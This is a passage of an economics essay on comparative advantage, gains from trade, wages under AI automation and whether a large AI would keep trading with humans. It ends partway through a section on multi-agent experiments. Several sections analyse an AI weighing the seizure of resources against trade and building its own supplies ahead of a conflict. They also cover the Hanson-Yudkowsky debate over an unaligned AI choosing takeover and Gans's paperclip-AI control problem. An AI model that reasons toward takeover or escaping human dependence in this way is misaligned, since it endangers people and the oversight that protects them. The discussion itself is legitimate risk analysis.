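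The theorem doesn't guarantee a living wage either. It compares trade with what a party could produce alone, and someone who would starve alone may gain from a trade that leaves them barely fed. It also doesn't guarantee peace, because it assumes that ownership is secure.

### Japan opens its ports

The gains from trade are difficult to measure because nearly every market economy already trades, which leaves few closed economies for comparison. Japan is a rare exception. From 1639 its rulers forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and admitted only a few Dutch and Chinese ships. By the mid-1840s Japan's annual exports were about 1.2 cents per person. A powerful American naval squadron arrived in Tokyo harbour in 1853, Japan agreed to a trade treaty in 1858, and its ports opened in July 1859. In 1860 exports were 17 cents per person. Western powers also made Japan accept very low tariffs,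 averaging 2 to 3.5 per cent by 1866.

Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, checked whether Japan's new trade followed the pattern Ricardo's reasoning predicts. A country should export what it makes relatively cheaply and import what would be relatively expensive to make at home, so Japan's imports should have been worth more than its exports at the prices that prevailed before the ports opened. Bernhofen and Brown found that the imports were worth more in every year they tested.

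They then estimated how much Japan gained, in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005). They asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–1853 to afford what it could have consumed with open ports. Their measure is

gain ≤ (value of imports) − (value of exports),

with both valued at the old, closed-economy prices. Ricardo's example shows why this makes sense. At English labor costs, England imports wine worth 120 men and exports cloth worth 100, which gives the saving of 20. At Portuguese costs, Portugal imports cloth worth 90 and exports wine worth 80, which gives the saving of 10. The measure is exact there because Ricardo's costs don't change with output. If a country's costs rise as it makes more of its export, the measure overstates the gain, so it gives an upper bound.

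Japan suits this method well. Foreign governments forced it to open to trade, so the opening was not the result of an economic takeoff already under way. Its markets were fairly competitive, and Western machinery had barely arrived before the mid-1870s. Bernhofen and Brown could therefore scale down the trade of 1868–1875 to account for economic growth and use it to estimate what Japan would have traded twenty years earlier. They found prices for about 52 traded commodities.

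Their estimates range from 5.4 to 9.1 per cent of GDP, depending on the growth rate assumed for the years without good records. They conclude that the gain was most likely no larger than 8 or 9 per cent. It was probably not far below that, because Japan more than doubled its raw silk output within ten years without a steep, lasting rise in the price of silk.

The estimate is less certain than it looks. Roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from woollen goods and muskets, which Japan either didn't make or made badly. The closed-economy prices of these goods are among the hardest to establish, and Bernhofen and Brown had to infer them from a handful of sales by Dutch and Chinese traders. But even a large error in these prices would leave the gain far below the 65 per cent that J. Richard Huber suggested in 1971. Huber used the wages of urban workers instead of a measure of the whole economy's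 welfare, and the period he studied extended into the years when Western technology was spreading.

Later research on wages suggests that workers may not have shared in the country's gain. The historian Osamu Saito found that real wages did not rise over the period and perhaps fell substantially, with urban day laborers losing half of theirs. Up to a fifth of the labor force moved out of cotton textiles as foreign cloth and yarn came in.

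Bernhofen and Brown call Japan's opening to trade a "forced imposition". In 1864, Western ships shelled Shimonoseki, which helped end Japanese attempts to restrict trade. Individual merchants traded because it was profitable, but their government had allowed it under foreign pressure.

### A formula for the gains

For countries that already trade, economists have to work out what isolation would cost from the trade they observe. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in many standard models the answer depends on just two numbers:

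gain = 1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes on home goods, and ε is the trade elasticity. An elasticity of 5 means that if trade costs rise by 1 per cent, spending on imports falls by about 5 per cent relative to spending on home goods. The gain is the share of real income that the country would lose if all its trade stopped. (Arkolakis and colleagues define ε as a negative number, so their version has a minus sign in the exponent.)

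The simplest model behind the formula assumes that each country makes its own distinct good. The derivation goes like this:

1. A country earns its income by selling its own good, so its income rises and falls with the price of that good. Foreign events can make it poorer only by making imports dearer.
2. If import prices rise by a small percentage m, the cost of living rises by (1 − λ) × m, because only that share of spending goes on imports.
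3. Buyers switch to home goods. The ratio of import spending to home spending falls by ε × m per cent, which means that λ rises by ε × (1 − λ) × m per cent.
4. Dividing one result by the other, real income falls by 1/ε per cent for each 1 per cent rise in λ.
5. Adding up these small steps until λ reaches 1, where the country buys nothing from abroad, leaves it with λ^(1/ε) of its original real income.

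In 2000, imports made up 7 per cent of spending in the United States, so λ was 0.93. Arkolakis and colleagues took elasticities between 5 and 10 from earlier studies, which put the American gains from trade between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of real income. An economy that buys over a third of its goods abroad would lose several times as much:

| Share of spending on home goods (λ) | Loss without trade if ε = 10 | Loss without trade if ε = 5 |
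|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.93 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.65 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.40 | 8.8% | 16.7% |

In *Trade Theory with Numbers*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) applied the formula to 2008 data with an elasticity of 5. The gains were 1.5 per cent for Brazil, 1.7 for Japan and 1.8 for the United States, but 7.6 for Slovakia, 8.0 for Ireland and 8.1 for Hungary. Smaller countries tend to gain more because they make a narrower range of things and buy more from abroad.

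Surprisingly, the same formula covers many models. In some, people gain because they can buy foreign varieties, and in others because workers move to the goods or firms in which they are most productive. Given the same λ and ε, the total gains are the same in all of them. The result requires strong assumptions, including balanced trade and an elasticity that stays constant as trade falls from today's level to zero. I doubt the elasticity would stay constant if a country were really cut off, because the country could probably replace the first imports it lost more easily than the last.

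### Why some estimates are larger

Factories also buy foreign parts and materials, so more expensive imports raise the cost of domestic goods too. Arkolakis and colleagues show that with competitive markets the exponent then becomes 1/(εβ), where β is labor's share of production costs and the rest is spent on goods from other producers. If β is one half and ε is 5, the loss rises from 1.4 to 2.9 per cent at λ = 0.93, and from 8.3 to 15.8 per cent at λ = 0.65.

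Averages across the whole economy can also hide dependence on a few goods. With several sectors, the loss is

1 − λ₁^(η₁/ε₁) × λ₂^(η₂/ε₂) × …,

where each sector has its own home share λ, its own elasticity ε and a share η of total spending. Take an invented economy that spends nine-tenths of its income on things it makes entirely itself and one-tenth on computer chips, of which it makes 30 per cent. Its overall λ is 0.93, as in the United States in 2000. If foreign chips are hard to replace, with an elasticity of 1, losing them costs 11.3 per cent of real income. With an elasticity of 5 the loss is 2.4 per cent, which is still well above the 1.4 per cent from the simple formula.

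If this economy made no chips, the formula would give a loss of 100 per cent, however little it spent on them. That extreme result comes from assuming that every sector is essential. But even if only some imports are essential, a low import bill is poor evidence of independence.

Levchenko and Zhang found that formulas which ignore differences between sectors understate the gains from trade in their model by as much as two-thirds. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's *The US Gains from Trade* reviews estimates that range from 2 to 8 per cent of US GDP, at a time when about 8 cents of each dollar of spending went on imports. The estimates therefore depend a good deal on the choice of model, but even by the highest of them, the United States would keep 92 per cent of its income without trade.

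### What a large agent would lose by not trading

An agent that makes nearly everything it needs, and can replace the rest fairly easily, has little to lose by ending trade. At λ = 0.99 and an elasticity of 5, the loss is 0.2 per cent. A modest benefit from independence, such as safety from being cut off, could outweigh that loss. So could the gains from seizing what the agent used to buy, if seizing it took few enough resources.

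An AI system that depends on others for most of its inputs would lose a lot if trade stopped. If it produced only 5 per cent of what it used, the simple formula would put its loss at about 45 per cent, and the true loss could be total if it had no other source of chips or electricity. The case for trade is therefore strongest while an AI is small and dependent. It weakens as the AI builds its own supplies, which an AI that expected a conflict could do in preparation.

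The formula leaves out what an agent learns from its partners. Bernhofen and Brown excluded the Western technology that later transformed Japan, and they think such longer-run effects of trade probably matter much more for national income than the 8 or 9 per cent they measured. A large AI might likewise lose far more if it stopped receiving human research than if it stopped receiving human goods, but only while people kept discovering things it could not discover as easily itself.

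## Does a far weaker trading partner keep anything worth buying?

Comparative advantage means that an advanced AI and people could both gain from some trades. It doesn't mean that the AI would bother to make those trades, or that people could live on what it paid. If property were safe, so that the AI couldn't take what it wanted, people could still earn money from things they own, but economists disagree about whether anyone would still pay for people's work.

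### Hamburgers and cat videos

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gives an example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. To make a video, the person gives up one hamburger and the AI gives up four. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in videos, despite using 500 times as much energy as the AI to make one.

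If a person trades one video for two of an AI's hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

The AI saves 10 joules, about the energy needed to lift a litre of water by one metre. If it uses more than that to find the person, explain what it wants and check the video, the trade isn't worth making. A better price wouldn't help much, since the AI would save only 15 joules even if the person accepted a single hamburger and so gained nothing. If the AI became a thousand times more efficient at both tasks, its saving at the original price would shrink to a hundredth of a joule, while the person would be just as slow to deal with.

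The person could offer to cover the AI's expenses out of the energy saved, but would do much better to sell the energy and stop working, because the AI can make 2,000 hamburgers with 10,000 joules. In this example, safe property is worth a great deal to the person and labor is worth almost nothing.

### Would an AI trade with us if we don't trade with ants?

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and driving off other insects. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could carry off the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor each day. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so they might work for $5, whereas human cleaners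 charge about $35 an hour.

In her view, people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle.

Grace is probably right about why nobody hires ants, but being able to communicate isn't enough to keep a job. Horses followed commands and worked for hay, and people still replaced most of them with engines. If a robot could sweep the cafeteria for $1 a day, the ants would lose the work even if they spoke English, because the sugar they eat costs $3. Grace accepts that the analogy is limited in a similar way, since ants can do many things that people can't, but AI may eventually do everything that people can.

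A customer also has to spend time explaining a job to a human worker. The blogger Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than the explanation takes.

### The ceiling on wages

An employer who can use an AI won't pay a person more than it would cost to have the AI do the same work. This puts a ceiling on the hourly wage w:

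w ≤ α × r,

where α is the computing capacity that the AI needs to do an hour of the person's work, and r is what a unit of that capacity could earn in its best other use. If the person needs more instruction or checking than the AI, the ceiling is lower by that amount.

Suppose the translation system from the earlier examples could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with 10 kilowatt-hours of computing, which costs $1 in electricity. If customers had booked all its chips, doing the bookkeeping would mean turning away $3 of translation work, so the system would gain by paying a bookkeeper anything up to $3. If some of the chips were idle, it would pay no more than $1. The value of human work therefore depends on how scarce computing capacity is, and nothing in the formula ensures that the maximum pay is enough to live on.

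### Will computing capacity stay scarce?

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. Computing capacity will always be finite, and people don't need any to think. The more productive AI becomes, the more its owners lose by using it for ordinary work.

In Smith's example, a gigaflop of computing power produces $1,000 of value when used for a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor gets the work.

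Newman objects that people would often do worse work with the same materials, and that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. In the doctor example, a patient needs only one appointment, which is worth $200 with the human and $1,000 with the AI. The patient would choose the human only if the human's fee were more than $800 below the price of the gigaflop the AI would use.

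| Price of a gigaflop | Most a patient would pay the human doctor |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $900 | $100 |
| $800 | $0 |

If the price of computing fell by 60 per cent, from $2,000 to $800, the human doctor would be out of work, even though $800 is still far above a doctor's usual fee.

Smith thinks that no amount of computing capacity would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would always find more valuable uses for it. But the wage ceiling depends on what the last unit of capacity earns, not on the most valuable use. Companies have a reason to build more data centres as long as a new one earns more than it costs, and with enough competition they would keep building until the price of capacity fell to the cost of the chips, power and buildings. If the translation system's rivals could supply computing for 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, including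 the cost of chips, the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage would fall from $3 to $1.20, however valuable the best uses of AI had become.

Newman put a similar argument to Smith in emails he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why someone who cared only about wealth would feed and house human workers instead of using the same land, energy and materials to make more AI. Smith had pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that the world economy could still build more factories, or keep building older types. Smith agreed, and wrote that the long-run outcome would depend on technology.

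Smith and Newman ended up fairly close. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if something naturally limited the supply of AI, or if governments limited the energy that data centres could use. Governments could also share out the income from natural resources so people wouldn't need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become very poor, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit on AI. When Smith reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid jobs possible, not certain, and he favoured legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use.

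Recent figures partly support each side. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page listing the research institute's reports, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once. That is far fewer than the several billion people who work, although a copy can work day and night. But the same chips could run billions of copies of more efficient open models. A September 2026 report found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The report measured performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of doing a whole job may be falling more slowly.

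### Short of chips or short of energy

The kind of shortage matters as well as its size. If energy limits AI, a higher energy price raises the ceiling on wages by making computing more expensive, but it also makes food and heating more expensive. These effects roughly cancel out, so people can live on their wages only if the AI needs more energy to do a day's work than a person needs to live for a day.

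A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting the energy used for farming and housing. The translation system uses 80 kilowatt-hours to do eight hours of bookkeeping, so by this rough measure a bookkeeper could still earn enough to eat. If the system became 34 times more efficient, the bookkeeper could no longer earn enough, whatever the price of energy.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which argues that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts, gives a similar condition. Its example is an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If the AI is short of chips, it may gain by hiring people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live and their work frees its chips for finding primes. It could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. If the AI is short of energy, it would rather do the maintenance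 itself, because it uses less energy than people do.

Some people think human labor could stay valuable long after AI becomes more capable in general. Humans may remain better than robots at some delicate manual jobs, and companies may struggle to collect training data for others. This seems reasonable, because abilities don't all improve at the same speed. Some also argue that comparative advantage could in theory keep people employed indefinitely, even after AI is better at everything. That would require a lasting shortage of something AI needs, such as chips. But an AI short of chips has a strong reason to make more, and chip factories and data centres use land and energy, which people need too.

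### Restrepo's model of full automation

Economists have modeled this argument formally. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing capacity, that total capacity grows without limit, and that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

The model divides work into two kinds. Sustained growth requires more and more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but can continue with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which might include hospitality and live performance. Restrepo proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Leaving any bottleneck entirely to people would hold back growth, because the supply of human labor is fixed in the model while computing capacity keeps rising. The AI economy is like the large England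 in the earlier version of Ricardo's example, which had to keep making wine because Portugal was too small to supply enough.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the world's computing capacity, H is the additional capacity needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of capacity. A worker therefore earns the value of the computing capacity that he or she saves, which is exactly the wage ceiling. People who do supplementary work earn less than the ceiling, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

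Labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can now perform at most 10²¹ operations a second and might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. At that point, even if each of ten billion people were worth 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of his range, their share of income would be about one part in 10²⁶. But today, even at his lowest figure of 10¹⁵ per person, people together have thousands of times the capacity of all computers.

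A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI, since any group of workers could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before. This argument works only if labor and computing capacity are the only scarce inputs. If the workers also need land, they have to outbid AI companies for it. Even then, he argues, the total income from wages and land would rise. This would help landowners, but might not help people who have only their labor to sell.

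In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that materials such as rare earth minerals may also limit growth. They point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, so his result doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also doubt that computing capacity will keep growing so fast. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than AI at many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of AI performance has recently fallen much faster than that, but installing a system in a workplace involves other costs.

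### Other models, other assumptions

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages depend on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. Tasks in the model differ in how much computing they require, and AI automates the simplest first. If there is a limit, AI eventually does every task; otherwise, people always have some work that AI can't do.

Wages rise at first, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but then fall as automation continues. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the model, explains that automation tends to push wages down, while investment in machines that help people do their remaining tasks pushes them up. If automation is too fast, wages can fall even before every task is automated. Full automation takes twenty years in one scenario and five in another, but these figures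 come from assumptions about how difficult human tasks are, which nobody has measured well.

Wages have risen over two centuries of automation, but Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the usual optimism about automation may not apply to AI that can replace people in all kinds of work. A standard production formula shows how wages might fall. Suppose a third of income goes to the owners of land and machines, and AI increases the supply of labor a thousandfold. If land and machinery stayed the same, the wage would fall to a tenth of its old level. If they also increased a thousandfold, the wage wouldn't change. AI may help people build machines quickly, but it can't easily make more land, so better technology would have to make up for the shortage of land to keep wages from falling.

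*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with a more extreme result, in which strong and weak agents stop trading altogether. Each agent divides its money between its own products and those of others, and a fixed amount of money circulates forever. With two agents, trade happens only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose both spend everything on each other, so that each holds half the money on average. If one switches to buying only its own products while the other continues as before, it ends up with all the money, twice as much as before. It will therefore keep trading only if the other's products are at least twice as good per dollar.

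If there are two powerful AI agents and two humans, the AI agents buy only from themselves or each other. Humans who bought from the AI agents would gradually lose all their money, so the humans also trade only among themselves.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a dollar spent on a powerful agent's products benefits any buyer more than a dollar spent on a weaker agent's. The model has no separate goods and no prices that adjust. In Armstrong's example, the AI buys a video because it costs less than making one. Cai and colleagues rule out such bargains by assumption, so their result is weak evidence against trade based on comparative advantage. They plan to include different types of products in later work.

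### What happened to horses?

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their jobs to machines. According to Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen since 1890 by about 40 per cent worldwide and about 90 per cent in Europe. Smith notes that food for horses meanwhile became cheaper. Horses disappeared from cities because stables took up valuable land and caring for the animals took human time. They could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

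The same could happen to human wages. A person may be able to do useful work and still cost more to feed and house than an AI costs to run. But unlike horses, which depended entirely on their owners to keep and breed them, many people have savings, houses or pensions to live on if their work loses value. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse under full automation while most people become much better off, partly through income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this view. People with no investments would need help from someone else.

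Unlike horses, people can also vote for taxes, public payments or limits on data centres. This protection depends on governments continuing to answer to voters. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power.

Finally, people sometimes want a human to do the work. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but spectators still follow human tournaments. Restrepo argues that enough computing capacity could in principle make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether parents would turn down far better medical care for a sick child because it lacked that touch. But he adds that replacing people may take too much computing capacity to be practical, so hospitality, live performance and entertainment could remain human work. His argument is strong for medicine but weak for sport, where human effort is much of what the audience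 pays for.

How much such work could pay depends on how much money people have from other sources. Suppose that people receive R in income from property and public payments, and spend a share h of their total income on work that only a human can supply. If they have no other wages, their total wages W satisfy

W = h × (R + W), or W = hR / (1 − h).

If h is one-fifth, wages are a quarter of R. If R is zero, wages are also zero, no matter how much people want to hire one another.

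## Can copies of one AI replace outside trading partners?

Ricardo's argument for trade assumes that each party has a fixed labor force. An AI system's labor force isn't fixed, because anyone with its files and a spare chip can start another copy with the same skills.

Copying moves an AI's opportunity cost from labor to hardware. A chip that runs a bookkeeping copy can't run a translating copy at the same time, so an AI with a fixed stock of chips is much like Portugal with its fixed number of workers. Over a longer period, however, an AI can buy or build more chips whenever an additional copy would earn more than its chip costs. Copying alone doesn't supply those chips, or the energy and land they need.

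### Learning a skill once

A law firm that needs fifty tax specialists depends on fifty people who have each studied law, while an AI developer pays to train a model in tax law once, and every copy then has the skill.

Copies of one AI might divide their work even though each could know everything. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and economics, gives a reason in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He expects copies to be highly specialized in complex skills and tacit knowledge, because these take up many of a model's parameters (the numbers in which it stores what it has learned), and a model with more parameters costs more to run. Plain facts take up few parameters, so a plumbing copy and a physics copy would share most of them.

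Learning the details of a particular job also costs money. Suppose ten copies serve ten clients, and reading one client's file takes $5 of computing. The reading costs $50 in total if each copy keeps to one client, but $500 if every copy works for every client. Smith's weaver similarly saves time by staying at the loom.

The fixed-cost condition from Smith's theorem shows when a copy should learn a skill that the AI now buys. The translation system, for example, needs someone to check translated contracts against foreign law. In this example, with invented figures, an outside firm charges $30 per contract. Training a copy and keeping it up to date with new laws would cost $600,000 a year, plus $6 per contract for computing, including what the chips could have earned elsewhere. The copy would cost less than the firm above 600,000 / (30 − 6) = 25,000 contracts a year.

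| Contracts per year | Cost of each check by a trained copy | Price of each check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $126.00 | $30 |
| 25,000 | $30.00 | $30 |
| 100,000 | $12.00 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | $6.60 | $30 |

A firm with human staff can't move down this table in the same way, because it has to train each person separately. If training costs $60,000 a year per lawyer and each lawyer checks 2,000 contracts a year, training adds $30 to each check whether the firm has one lawyer or five hundred. Unlike Smith's Highland farmer, who had to be his own butcher, a large enough AI could have enough work of its own to keep specialists busy. Only its hardware would then limit how finely it could divide the work.

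But outside suppliers can use AI too. Suppose a specialist trains a model at the same cost and checks 200,000 contracts a year for many customers. Each check costs it $9. If competition keeps its price near that level, a translation system with 100,000 contracts would save money by buying checks at $9 instead of doing them itself at $12. Copying therefore favours whoever can spread the cost of learning over the most demand. That could be the AI itself or a specialist serving everybody else. If the AI wins by selling checks to all the others, it still relies on trading partners as its customers.

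### Make or buy

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that people form firms because buying everything they need on the market, including each other's labor, has costs. The business school IMD illustrates these costs with a cloth maker who would have to find a spinner, bargain over every yard of yarn and hire a lawyer to write a contract for each afternoon's work. Inside a firm, a manager just tells an employee what to do.

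Authority also has costs, because managers have more to oversee and make more mistakes as a firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm will expand until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market. In the contract example, the system's own check costs $3 more than the specialist's, so the system should buy the specialist's check if finding the specialist, agreeing on terms and inspecting the work cost less than $3 per contract.

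Patel thinks that AI will greatly reduce the costs inside the firm. Google's chief executive can't oversee some 200,000 employees personally, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and negotiate every deal. Because they would be copies, they would not advance their own careers at the company's expense. They could also exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words, which he thinks would nearly eliminate misunderstandings. He expects firms to become much larger as a result, though he gives his essay only a 25 per cent chance of roughly describing how such firms will work.

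The weak point is that AI could lower both of the costs that Coase's rule compares. "The Coasean Singularity", a paper quoted in the Blockworks newsletter *The Breakdown*, argues that AI agents will make it cheaper to find out what people want, verify who they are and enforce contracts. If the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of managing copies, firms should shrink. Patel makes a good case that managing copies will become cheap, but says much less about how the cost of buying will change.

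He also doubts that a single firm must end up running the whole economy. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, he argues that planning inside a firm can be more efficient than market competition for a while, but that the plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses supply. A firm that grew too large could keep improving by its own standards while losing touch with what anyone wants. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a radical concentration of the world economy by human-level AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

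### Could one system outgrow an economy of specialists?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on Hanson's blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities.)

Hanson had set out much of his position in an earlier essay. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) claimed that futurists habitually imagine technologies that depend far too little on the rest of the world. He suspected that this habit comes from evolution, since people's minds developed in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. One of his examples is a tiny general-purpose factory that can make anything, including copies of itself. Control over individual atoms would directly cheapen only the equipment used in manufacturing, which he put at about 5 per cent of GDP. The factory would also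 have to automate everything else that manufacturers do, including quality control and waste disposal.

Another of Hanson's examples is the "local singularity", in which one small group makes a string of rapid advances and becomes strong enough to take over everything. This would require a technology whose progress depends only on advances in its own field, and those advances alone would have to be enough for world power. Hanson knew of no such technology. Designing smaller chips, for instance, keeps getting harder, and the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

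Yudkowsky thought that AI would be the exception. In comments on Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008), he distinguished three possible worlds:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even if the participants keep their technology to themselves.
- Progress is steeper, so that one participant will pull ahead by compound growth if they don't share technology, but none will if they do.
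- Progress contains cliffs, or is hard to share. One participant can make a further discovery after all the sharing and gain the option of taking over.

He placed AI in the third scenario. An AI that got there first and had no concern for people might value sharing technology and trading at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000, and he thought it would obviously choose to take over.

Hanson accepted that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight instead of trading, but he denied that Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect such a lead. He argued that people can frame any new technology as a war, and that believing this tends to bring the war about. Most conflicts take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm. The numbers 10 and 1,000 don't settle the disagreement, because they apply only if taking over is already possible.

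The disagreement is about how fast a system would grow by itself. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world doubles every fifteen years, roughly the rate Hanson gives for the twentieth century. It would overtake everyone else combined in about seven years. If cutting itself off from trade slowed it to the world's rate, it would never catch up. Being able to copy workers doesn't guarantee the faster growth, since the copies might run out of chips or of other people's discoveries to build on.

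A system that starts out large needs less of an advantage. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that a country with more than half of world output could refuse to trade and still outgrow the others. This follows if larger economies grow faster, which is how Hanson himself explains the isolated regions. Such a country could also trade only on terms that preserved its lead, though this would be hard to sustain if its technology leaked.

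A firm can also pull ahead without isolating itself. In a comment on Hanson's *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, a reader called Google the more worrying model. It takes in knowledge from the whole world but keeps many of its own tools private, and its only cost is the money it could have earned by selling them. This is a serious objection to Hanson's view, because such a firm benefits from the worldwide division of labor without sharing all of its own advances.

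Events since 2008 have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected software to become collectively smarter than people long before anyone built one program with broad human abilities, and he took an interest in Cyc, a project to give software common-sense knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, judges that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, since modern language models don't need anything from it. But a reader commenting on the review notes that computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky's view implied. An AI that needs enormous numbers of chips depends on the many firms that make them, which fits Hanson's account better than a breakthrough in someone's basement would.

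### Local knowledge and shared mistakes

A large AI might still do worse than a market because it knows less. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much economic knowledge consists of short-lived local facts, such as which ship will sail half-empty. No central planner could gather it all, but prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though most never learn what caused the shortage.

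Patel's central AI would weaken this argument, since it could learn from everything its copies saw in every branch and workshop. But it still would not know what outsiders had no reason to reveal. A customer may not know what she would pay for a better translation until two firms offer her one, and the copies can't discover it by talking among themselves. Hayek's point therefore applies more to an AI firm's dealings with outsiders than to what happens inside the firm.

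Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that three advisers each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and a firm goes with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time. If the three are copies that fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and adding more copies would not help. Real copies fall in between, because language models answer with some randomness and may see different information. For a firm that relies on many copies, a second opinion from a differently trained outsider could still be worth buying, even if the outsider were less able on average.

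### Can an AI control the agents it delegates to?

An AI that divides its work also has to trust the agents that do it. The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this to the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To take over the world's resources, the AI would first have to develop the capability to gain power. If it did so by creating another AI that specialized in gaining power, the new AI might take resources for itself and leave fewer for paperclips, which is the same problem that humans face with AI. Gans shows that, with some designs for self-improvement, the paperclip AI would therefore choose not to develop the capability.

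This gives an AI a reason not to specialize internally in one field, and it makes a takeover less likely even without trade. The result holds only if the AI cannot solve the control problem. Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, assumes instead that a superintelligent AI would be strong enough to control any agent it delegated to.

Patel's copies seem to avoid Gans's problem, since an exact copy of a paperclip AI also has the goal of making paperclips. However, exact copies are not specialists. As a developer retrains a copy for one line of work, it becomes more useful there, but it may become harder to know what else has changed. Gans's problem also would not restrain an AI whose final goal is power, because it has no other purpose to protect. Gans concludes in his VoxEU column *AI and the paperclip problem* that the greater risk is that a person will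 build an AI with the goal of acquiring power, and that it will succeed.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Developers already run groups of AI agents on shared tasks, so some of these claims can be tested. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget.

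There were four kinds of team. In the first, the agents had no contact and a program joined their answers together. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed. The fourth also had a lead agent, but its members exchanged some messages with each other.

| Type of task | Success of one agent | Success of the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
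| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead agent) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (no contact) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (lead agent and messages) |
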